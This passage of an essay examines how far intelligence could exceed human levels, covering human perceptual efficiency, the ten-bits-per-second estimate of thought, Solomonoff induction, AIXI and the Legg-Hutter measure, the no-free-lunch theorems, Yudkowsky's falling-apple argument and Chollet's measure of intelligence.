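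Words give even lower scores. Pelli, Farell and Moore (2003), in *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, start from the finding that people detect a striped pattern part by part, so their efficiency falls in inverse proportion to the number of stripes. Ten years later Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, described the general pattern with the formula

η = η₁ n^(k − 1)

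where η is the efficiency for an object with n features, η₁ is the efficiency for a single feature and k measures how well the person combines features. If k = 1, a person combines them perfectly and efficiency stays the same however many there are. If k = 0, efficiency falls in proportion to 1/n. For printed letters and words, k was about 0.08.

A four-letter word has perhaps 28 features. People detect a brief tone or a small patch of stripes with about 20 per cent efficiency. If they detect each feature of a word with the same efficiency, the formula predicts 0.9 per cent for the whole word. The measured value was roughly 1 per cent, whether people read the word or heard it. Practice apparently doesn't remove this inefficiency. *Grouping in object recognition* estimates that people read a billion letters in a lifetime, yet they still recognise each one by detecting many simple features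 separately.

| Task | Efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the contrast of simple patterns | 20–70%, later about 10% in some conditions | *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* |
| Detecting a brief tone or patch of stripes | 20% | Dubois and colleagues |
| Identifying a letter | 12–16% | Tjan and colleagues |
| Recognising a simple solid object | 3–8% | Tjan and colleagues |
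| Detecting whether such an object is there | 1.5–5% | Tjan and colleagues |
| Identifying a four-letter word | About 1% | Dubois and colleagues |

Efficiency therefore tends to fall as tasks become more complex, but not always. People were less efficient at detecting silhouettes than at recognising them, although detection sounds simpler. This is probably because the ideal observer detects a silhouette by adding up light over its whole area, which people do badly. Liu, Knill and Kersten, in *Object classification for human and ideal observers*, trained people to recognise an irregular object made of thick wire from 11 viewpoints, then asked which of two noisy views matched it better. Efficiency reached 20 per cent, well above the scores for cones and pyramids.

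The number of parts the brain treats as separate seems to matter more than complexity. Dubois's team found that people who saw and heard the same word at once combined the two signals well, with k around 0.75. In the team's survey of 23 papers, k averaged 0.89 when two signals seemed to belong to one object and 0.37 when they didn't. In most cases the team had to guess whether the signals seemed to belong to one object, because few of the papers addressed that question.

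Familiarity with the task may also matter. In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, three people judged which of two clips of natural scenes moved faster. They never saw the same clip twice, and they performed similarly to an ideal observer. Natural selection has acted on the ability to judge motion in natural scenes for a very long time, but reading is too recent for selection to have shaped it, and few animals have ever needed to find a pyramid in visual noise.

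These results count against the inference from the senses to thought. Efficiency already drops from tens of per cent to about 1 per cent across tasks that involve no reasoning. The series cannot extend to designing an experiment or running a company, because nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would do in those tasks.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister compare the rate at which a person takes in information with the rate at which they put it out. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

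Other activities give similar rates. An expert studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 18 bits per second. The full list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity of cognitive control, the ability to select and prioritise information, at only 3 to 4 bits per second.

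The input is far larger. Each cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has six million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister put the ratio of input to output at about 100 million and call it possibly the largest unexplained number in brain science. Noise in neurons can't account for this ratio, because a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

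They suspect that evolutionary history is part of the answer. The first nervous systems steered simple animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this restriction to one path. Our ancestors' surroundings also changed slowly enough for 10 bits per second to be sufficient. If so, selection stopped improving the speed of deliberate thought because faster thought wasn't worth having, long before it reached a physical limit. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so a deep mystery.

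The figure depends heavily on what counts as output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that this leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they argue that such control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. According to a statement from Case Western Reserve University, where Sauerbrei works, he called the result "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including walking could give much higher rates.

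That objection seems right, and it narrows the claim to deliberate thought and action. Any such figure is also a limited measure of intelligence. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys at most about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. The grandmaster chooses better moves, but bit counts don't measure that, so a machine could produce a billion bits per second and still choose badly.

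### The least intelligent species that could start a civilisation

A popular argument, which reaches the opposite conclusion from the one about the senses, is that humans are about as unintelligent as a species can be and still start a civilisation. In a LessWrong discussion started by DragonGod, one participant pointed out that people today have essentially the same mental abilities as their ancestors 20,000 years ago. Slightly less intelligent hominids had lived for millions of years without building civilisations, while humans built them almost as soon as they were able to, on an evolutionary timescale. Humans would then be like the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach, which was presumably very bad at living on land. Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence*.

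The timing weakens this argument. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and had a brain of about modern size early in that period, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If intelligence was the only thing missing, civilisation should have come much sooner. A more stable climate, larger populations or a slowly growing stock of knowledge may have mattered more. If so, humans could have been intelligent enough for civilisation long before it began, and by an unknown margin.

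The long pause in brain growth also supports the main reply, that greater intelligence was already bringing diminishing returns. On this view, intelligence gave humans such an advantage that selection would have kept increasing it as long as the gains were worthwhile. Since brains stopped growing, more intelligence must have brought little extra benefit.

However, selection stops where the next improvement would do as much harm as good. For brains, the harms include a greater need for food and more dangerous births. Data centres have to pay for electricity and chips instead, so their stopping point could be far higher. An increase in intelligence could also be enormously useful to a species and still not spread, because others can copy inventions. When one person invents a better spear, the neighbours share the benefit, but only the inventor has the burden of a bigger brain.

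Neither argument shows how high intelligence can go. Humans may be near the bottom of the range that can build a civilisation (the first argument) and also near the top of what was worthwhile for an ape (the reply).

DragonGod has a different reason for doubting that intelligence could go far beyond ours. On this view, humans are universal learners, able to understand anything given enough time and paper, and nothing can be more than universal. A machine might be faster, remember more and think about many things at once, but it wouldn't solve problems that people could never solve. Another participant asked at what IQ this universality begins. If there is no sharp boundary, universality is a matter of degree, and something could have more of it than the cleverest human. This is a good objection, and even a true universal learner might need longer than the age of the universe to understand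 some things.

### What the differences between people show

Human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with the brains of other species, yet people perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. If tiny differences between brains matter this much, perhaps a few more would take people far beyond the present best.

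Harmful mutations would produce a wide range of human ability whether or not improvement was possible, so the range doesn't show that it is. Each generation adds new mutations, and selection removes them slowly. AI Impacts points out that although breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, adding a random part wouldn't necessarily make it better. The most able people may be so partly because they have the fewest harmful mutations. Productivity also depends on training, motivation and luck, so a tenfold difference in output need not reflect a tenfold difference in any property of the brain.

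Genetics can be used to make a shaky estimate of the room for improvement. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, that each has a better and a worse version with equal effects, and that both versions are equally common. Everyone inherits two copies at each place, so the number of better copies averages 10,000 out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. A person with all 20,000 would be 10,000/71, or about 141, genetic standard deviations above the average. If genes account for half of the variation in test scores, this equals about 100 standard deviations in test scores. The physicist Stephen Hsu popularised an estimate of about that size.

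The same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for height. Height has a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, and genes account for about 80 per cent of the variation. If 10,000 places in the genome affect height, the arithmetic implies that the tallest possible person would be nearly nine metres taller than average, and so unable to stand up. The calculation assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far beyond the range in which anyone has measured them.

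The result also depends heavily on how common the worse versions are. If selection has nearly removed them, so that each makes up only 1 per cent of copies, the average person has just 200 to lose, and the room for improvement falls from 100 standard deviations to 10.

Geneticists also don't know which versions are better. They estimate thousands of tiny effects from noisy data, so anyone who always picks the version that looks better will partly be selecting for errors in the estimates. Some of the apparent effects come from upbringing, since parents provide a home as well as genes, and comparisons between siblings give smaller effects. A version that raises test scores might also cause harm elsewhere in the body.

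Human biology could still plausibly produce people more able than anyone alive. Breeders in Illinois selected maize for oil content for a century and raised it from about 5 per cent to about 20, far outside the original range. But the figure of 100 standard deviations is a product of the assumptions, and IQ scores that high have no meaning.

### Evolved and engineered designs

Engineers have competed with evolution in a few areas where both can be measured, and the clearest is capturing energy from sunlight. Over a growing season, a crop typically stores about 1 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on it as plant matter. Biologists put the theoretical maximum for photosynthesis at around 5 or 6 per cent. An ordinary solar panel turns more than 20 per cent into electricity. Making fuel from that electricity might lose a third of the energy, but the fuel would still hold more than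 ten times as much as the crop stores from the same sunlight.

The first step of photosynthesis is nearly perfect, because almost every photon that the plant's light-harvesting machinery absorbs moves an electron. Most of the losses come from elsewhere. Plants can't use about half of the energy in sunlight, the chemistry that follows wastes more, and the plant burns some of its sugar to stay alive. A biologist who measured only the first step would wrongly conclude that evolution had reached the limit, and we risk the same mistake if we infer from the senses that human thinking is also at its limit.

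A wandering albatross glides about 20 metres forward for every metre it drops, while the best gliders people have built manage more than 60. The gliders' wings are many times longer, but size is something engineers can change. Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometres per hour, roughly eight times as fast as a swift in level flight.

These comparisons show that a long history of selection doesn't rule out large improvements by a different technology. But we can't use them to estimate how much thinking could improve, because the size of an improvement depends on what is measured. The albatross feeds itself, heals and reproduces, which a glider can't do. Plants grow from seed, without the factories that solar panels require. A machine might likewise answer far more questions correctly than a person but use more energy or need many more examples.

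## What is the most that any learner could get out of its data?

Even a machine that needed far fewer examples than a person would face a limit, because any set of data contains only so much evidence. For some simple problems, statisticians can calculate this limit exactly. Suppose someone tosses a coin to estimate p, its probability of landing heads.

The natural estimate is the share of tosses that came up heads. After n tosses, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

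√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the standard error is 0.05, so estimates such as 0.45 and 0.55 are common. In the 1940s the statisticians Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao independently showed that no *unbiased* estimate, meaning one that is right on average whatever the probability of heads, p, can have a smaller standard error. More intelligence doesn't help, because the number of heads contains all the information the tosses give about p.

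The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it to 0.025 takes 400 tosses. Telling a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from a fair one requires an error of about 0.005, which takes about 10,000 tosses.

Prior knowledge helps. Suppose the learner knows that the probability of heads for coins from this mint varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. That knowledge is worth another 100 tosses. Combined with 100 real ones, it reduces the typical error to 0.035, the same as for 200 tosses without it.

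### Choosing among hypotheses

Most learning involves choosing between explanations rather than measuring one number. If 2^k hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true, identifying it takes at least k bits of evidence. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can single out one hypothesis among at most about a million.

Reaching that minimum takes questions that split the remaining hypotheses in half. If 90 per cent of them predict the answer "yes", a question will usually eliminate the other 10 per cent and occasionally eliminate the 90 per cent, which averages to 18 per cent. Unreliable answers also provide less information. If one answer in ten is wrong, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so collecting 20 bits takes at least 38 answers.

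Hypotheses are rarely equally likely. One that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024 needs ten bits of evidence in its favour to reach even odds. A general theory of learning therefore has to specify which hypotheses to consider and how likely each is before any data arrive.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every hypothesis that a computer could run, and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. *Solomonoff induction* works as follows:

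1. Write the data as a string of bits and choose a programming language. In the theory, the language is that of a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.
2. Give each program of length L bits a weight of 2^−L, so that every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of writing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.
3. As data arrive, discard every program whose output disagrees with them.
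4. Predict that the next bit will be 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1.

A puzzle in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, shows why the weights matter. Most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. If the formula's program were 40 bits longer than the one for even numbers, then under Solomonoff induction, 10 would be about a trillion times more likely than 58.

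A hypothesis can also give probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that a coin lands heads, instead of definite predictions. Data then shift weight between hypotheses without eliminating any.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his method learns quickly. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source of the data. For each bit, take the difference between the predicted probability and the true one, and square it. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), the expected total of these squares over an endless sequence is at most

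(ln 2 / 2) K, or about 0.35 K.

For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total squared error is at most about 347. Over a million predictions, the average squared error is at most 0.00035, or a typical error of about two percentage points. Over a billion predictions, the typical error is at most about 0.06 percentage points.

The proof relies on the true source being one of the hypotheses, with a weight of at least 2^−1,000. Solomonoff's method therefore never gives the data less than 2^−1,000 times the probability that the true source gives them. The ratio between the two probabilities starts at 1, and each wrong probability lowers it on average. A squared error of e² lowers its natural logarithm by at least 2e², and the logarithm can fall by only 1,000 × ln 2, or 693, in total. The squared errors can therefore add up to no more than half of 693. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal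 Induction* (2011) gives a bound twice as large because it counts the error for 0 and the error for 1 separately.)

If the source involves no chance, the method makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight, and the weight can halve only 1,000 times before the true program is all that is left.

Solomonoff induction is a limit on learning for the same reason. Suppose a rival forecaster's program is 1,000 bits long. It can give the data at most 2^1,000 times the probability that Solomonoff induction gives them. Over a million predictions, that is an average advantage of at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction. A rival with a lot of built-in knowledge has a much longer program and could stay ahead for much longer. Genewein and colleagues therefore point out that a fair comparison with a trained AI model requires first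 giving Solomonoff induction the same training data.

### What the bound leaves open

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error but not when the errors happen. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes the bounds on total error as strong and those on any single prediction as weak. Someone who used Solomonoff's method for one important forecast would therefore have little assurance that the forecast was accurate.

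The guarantee also weakens when only part of the data follows a rule. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider a sequence in which every bit appears twice, such as 00 11 00 00 11, but the choice between 00 and 11 may follow no computable rule. Earlier researchers had shown that predictions of the second bit in each pair eventually become nearly perfect. But the known bound on the total squared error for such patterns grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, instead of in proportion to it. For patterns that a program can check within a fixed time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a bound that grows only as a power of the length.

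### The top of the Legg-Hutter scale

Prediction alone doesn't achieve anything, so Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to agents that act. He and Legg later used the extended theory to define a measure of intelligence. In this theory, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. The *environment* is whatever determines the observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and is rewarded if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

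The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, which can't exceed 1. An environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would get a higher score. They leave open how well people would do, since human brains specialise in the kinds of information that human senses provide.

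*AIXI* is the agent with the highest possible score, because it is defined to maximise the quantity that the score measures. Before each action, it uses Solomonoff's weights to work out which environments it could be in, considers every possible future in each, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

The agent with the highest average score can still do worse than others in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each, "Yes or no?" At first, only players who say yes get the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by saying no.

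Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised program may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI will eventually win as the range of tasks widens, provided that both have the same training data.

### Why nobody could run it

Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI is computable. Computing either would require knowing whether each program still running will ever produce its next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. The Legg-Hutter score isn't computable either. Its inventors suggested estimating it by testing agents on a random sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) found in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

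A real computer could approximate the ideal by running more programs for longer. About 3 × 10^60 strings of up to 200 bits could be programs. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which runs as fast as physics allows, would need about 190 years to run them all for one step each. Every ten extra bits of length multiplies that time by about 1,000. A brute-force learner would therefore reach the compute limit long before the learning limit.

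Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a computable agent can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because a large enough table could list what AIXI would do in every situation for a long time. The table exists mathematically, but no general method can fill it in.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. This does little harm to Solomonoff induction, and none in the long run, because a program can begin with an interpreter that translates one language into another. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, a source with a 1,000-bit description in one language needs at most 1,500 bits in the other, and the bound on the total squared error rises from 347 to 520.

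The choice of language can be disastrous for AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives one hypothesis a very large weight. Under this hypothesis, the world is normal as long as the agent follows a certain rule, such as doing nothing at all, but if the agent breaks the rule, it will never get any reward again.

AIXI will then obey the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. It also never discovers its mistake, because the threatening world looks exactly like the normal one to an agent that obeys. In a game that rewards correct predictions of random-looking bits, such a rule could make AIXI get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

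Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of language. Almost any computable agent scores close to the maximum under some language, and an AIXI built for one language may score close to the minimum under another.

Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their examples are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. The rigged language can be quite close to an ordinary one. If AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, any ordinary program can run in the rigged language with at most ten extra bits.

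More exploration would help, since an agent that sometimes broke the rule would learn that the threat was empty. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent guaranteed to learn in every environment would have to try actions it knew were probably dangerous. If some mistakes are fatal, an agent can't test every threat and stay safe.

These results weaken the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent more than they weaken the claim that Solomonoff induction is the best possible predictor. A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes and corrects its mistakes as the data arrive, whereas an agent's beliefs determine what it tries and therefore what data it sees.

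### An agent outside its own world

AIXI can't be computed, so its hypotheses, which are all computable, can't include an exact copy of AIXI. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it can't consider itself part of its environment or reason about another AIXI. If AIXI controlled a robot, for example, it couldn't accurately predict what would happen if the robot damaged the computer running AIXI.

The original AIXI is a limit for a learner that only exchanges messages with the world. Every real learner is part of the world it learns about, and other learners react to what it does. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues, in which agents consider environments that contain other universal agents.

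### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

Solomonoff induction takes only a few lines to define, but no simple computable program can do nearly as well on every sequence up to a given complexity, as Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

Legg set the standard for learning very low. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it ever stops making mistakes. It can have unlimited time, memory and data. The proof is short:

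1. Take any computable predictor and build a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every bit wrong.
2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping its answers, so the program is only slightly longer than the predictor itself.
3. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. A predictor that can learn *all* sequences with programs of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long.

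To learn every sequence that a program of up to 10,000 bits can generate, for example, a predictor must itself be about 10,000 bits long. Legg also showed that some predictors only slightly longer than this can learn all of those sequences. But beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, a standard mathematical system cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor. The argument resembles Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof. Legg concluded that research on very general predictors must eventually rely mainly on experiments.

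This theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because the sequences that require a complicated predictor are all extremely slow to compute. Legg gives a short program that will eventually learn any sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. Any sequence that a physical process could generate over a long period would easily meet this condition. But the program is far too slow to be practical, because it tries all programs up to a length that keeps growing. Legg notes that his argument also applies to computing time. Flipping a predictor's answers takes hardly any longer than making them, so a fast predictor must fail on some sequence that is nearly as fast to generate.

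### Why every learner needs assumptions

The *no-free-lunch theorems* seem to rule out general intelligence. In the best-known version, published by David Wolpert in 1996, a learner sees some examples and then has to classify new ones. If every possible labelling of the new examples is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average. With yes-or-no labels, each is right half the time, because any rule that succeeds under one labelling fails when the labels are reversed.

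The theorem is correct, but it assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which describes a world without patterns, where the past would almost never be a guide to the future. Fewer than one string of bits in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real data sets are highly compressible and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. Some learners can therefore be much better than others across nearly all the tasks people care about.

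The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can succeed without assumptions about the world. Solomonoff assumed that simple explanations are more likely, but not everyone accepts this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind the Legg-Hutter measure. It focuses mainly on decisions with missing data.

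Missing data can limit what a learner can find out, however much more data of the same kind it gets. Suppose a hospital gave a drug to half its patients, and 60 per cent of those who took it recovered. If every patient had taken the drug, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 30 per cent (if none of the others would have recovered) to 80 per cent (if all of them would have). Ten times as many records would leave the range just as wide. To narrow it, the learner needs either an assumption, such as that the two groups were alike, or an experiment that gives the drug to patients at random.

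AIXI has the same problem. Leike and Hutter explain that it learns to predict the results of its own actions, but generally not the results of actions it never takes.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The most famous claim about how much a perfect learner could discover comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. In it, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, receives about four million bits and spends ten years analysing them before the next batch arrives. After a few batches, scientists have worked out much of the physics of the universe the message came from.

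Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence that reasoned perfectly and watched a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity a serious candidate by the third frame, though perhaps not the leading hypothesis.

Three frames contain enough bits to specify the basic equations of physics. One colour image of 640 by 480 pixels takes 7.4 million bits, and even compressed to a tenth of that, it would be much longer than the equations. But most of those bits describe the apple's skin, the lighting and the background. Yudkowsky accepts that redundant bits add nothing, and that a bit provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

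A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the frames contain almost no evidence about gravity, though he agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from them. Two frames in which the apple turns slightly would suggest that it is a solid three-dimensional object, and a third would show that it is accelerating. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second.

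However, constant acceleration is not Newton's law of gravity, under which all masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^−12 newtons, ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds this force would move each apple about a nanometre, roughly a millionth of the width that one pixel might cover.

The video would even favor other explanations over Newton's theory, because it would show two objects falling side by side rather than towards each other. To explain this by gravity, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple lay far outside the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

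More video wouldn't help much. Newton's theory predicts that gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for every metre of height. If one set of three frames measures the apple's acceleration to within 10 per cent, detecting a change that small takes about 100 billion sets, by the same square-root rule as for the coin. That is 350 years of continuous video, and it works only if every other error averages out to zero. Effects of general relativity would be even harder to detect. Astronomers found evidence for the theory in a drift of Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in the slight bending of light as it passes the Sun.

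In Solomonoff's terms, these objections mean that if two theories predict the same pixels, the pixels can't change the theories' relative weight. If general relativity takes 200 bits more to write than "things accelerate downwards", it stays 2^200 times less likely, however long the superintelligence thinks about the frames. Solomonoff induction still considers general relativity, but only because it considers every computable theory, and that isn't what people usually mean by deducing a theory from evidence.

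Yudkowsky has a better defence, which relies on the fact that apples exist rather than on how they fall. He imagines a reasoner with infinite computing power that simulates every universe with simple laws and looks for ones that would produce the data. Describing an apple in detail from scratch takes a very long program. A program that contained the laws of physics and pointed to a place where apples exist might be shorter, since picking out one of the observable universe's 10^80 atoms takes only 266 bits. If so, the picture would be strong evidence for those laws.

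Nobody knows whether that program would be shorter. Our universe's laws leave a lot to chance, so the program would have to account for the chance events that led to this particular apple. titotal adds that the picture might come from a simulation with much simpler physics. His own example images of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

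The claim may therefore be true of a reasoner with infinite computing power, but not of any machine that could exist, because simulating whole universes until one produces the right apple is far beyond the compute limit. Yudkowsky says that he would bet against even a superintelligence coming close to using its sensory data efficiently. He could still be right that people fall far short of the ideal, even if he is wrong about the apple.

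A real machine could also read physics textbooks and do experiments, so it would not have to start from three frames. titotal argues more broadly that scientists discovered the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment built for the purpose. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out the wind. An intelligent machine could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it would still have to do them.

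### From the ideal to machines that people can build

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper end of a continuous scale of intelligence. They conclude that increasingly powerful systems can approach it but never reach it, and they think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence. In their view, how far AI gets will depend on whether effective compute stops growing or brings diminishing returns.

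Genewein and colleagues also see a link between Solomonoff induction and the training of today's language models. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for finding patterns that compress its data, which is a limited version of what Solomonoff induction does perfectly. Other researchers have shown that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does, with planning added on top. Genewein and colleagues take this as a reason to think that current methods could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical obstacle.

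Genewein and colleagues call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Today's models still have trouble learning continuously, using very long inputs and planning reliably. The theory also provides few practical designs. They compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't enough for an engineer to build a modern combustion engine. They suggest that people may build a superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory to practice. Hutter and Legg, who developed much of this theory, are among the report's co-authors, so it isn't an independent assessment of the theory's value.

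AIXI is far more capable than any possible machine, but this also doesn't show how far machines could surpass people. Genewein and colleagues say that the known limits make it hard to predict whether a superintelligence could do specific things, such as cure ageing. Solomonoff's bound applies to an endless stream of data from a source whose complexity, K, is known, and nobody has measured K for human biology or the economy.

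## Are people already close to the best possible learner?

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in gaining new skills, thinks people may be closer to the upper limit of intelligence than talk of superintelligence suggests. If intelligence is a ratio between what a system learns and what it had to learn from, that ratio has a maximum. If people are already near it, no machine could learn much better from the same evidence, though it could still think faster and remember more.

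### What Chollet's formula measures

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, starts from the complaint that developers can buy skill, by building the answers into a program or letting it practise without limit. So he divides what a system achieves by the information it needed. For each task, the score is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the overall measure is an average over a chosen set of tasks, with more weight on the ones that people care about.

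The last three quantities all refer to the shortest computer program that does the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the share of that program which the learner's built-in knowledge already supplies.
- *Experience* is the relevant information in the learner's practice, as a fraction of the program's length. Noise doesn't count, and repetition counts only if the learner missed the point the first time.
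- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that would still be missing if the learner had only its built-in knowledge and the simplest rule that fits all its practice examples.

Chollet illustrates the third with points on a line. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes". That rule fails if the next point, −0.1, is also a "yes". A program that stores both old points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but preparing for such surprises makes the program longer than the simplest rule.

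The formula has a maximum value, at least in a simple case. If the learner ends up with the shortest good program, and not by luck, then everything in that program came from either built-in knowledge or practice, so priors and experience add up to at least 1. The sum is exactly 1 only if the learner learns every relevant fact the first time it appears.

For example, if priors are 0.2 and generalisation difficulty is 0.6, a perfect learner needs 0.8 of experience and scores 0.6 per unit of skill. A learner that wastes most of its lessons needs 3.8 of experience and scores 0.15. The wasteful learner could raise its score fourfold, but no learner with the same priors and the same lessons could beat the perfect one.

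The formula measures only how efficiently a learner uses information. Chollet also mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but leaves these out of the formula, so two learners with equal scores could differ a millionfold in speed.

### How round is the ball?

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly spherical, he says, any improvement is marginal. The geometry is right, since a cube has 24 per cent more surface area than a ball of the same volume, but a twenty-sided die has only about 6.5 per cent more, so rounding the die can't reduce its surface area by much.

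The passage that Towell quotes leaves open whether people are the cube or the die. Towell reads it as a claim that human intelligence is already close to the bound, and he agrees when it comes to learning from few examples. In 2019 Chollet was more cautious. He wrote that there was no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that a system that was more efficient, or could learn a wider range of tasks, would be more intelligent than people.

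Nobody can answer this question by calculating a person's score, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. The argument that people are close to the best possible learner is therefore based on how impressive human learning looks, and on comparisons with machines that until recently learned much worse.

### Seven things at once

Towell objects that human learning suits the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or remembering a few landmarks. He thinks the no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that people learn badly on problems our ancestors never faced. But those theorems average over worlds without patterns, so they don't rule out a learner that is excellent at every problem that occurs in our universe.

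Chollet accepts the weaker claim that human learning is specialised, which doesn't depend on any theorem. He writes that people's inborn assumptions determine which kinds of skill they can acquire. He also proposes to measure machines on tasks that matter to people, and rejects the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter proposed. A learner could be close to the best possible on tasks that matter to people and still be far from it on others.

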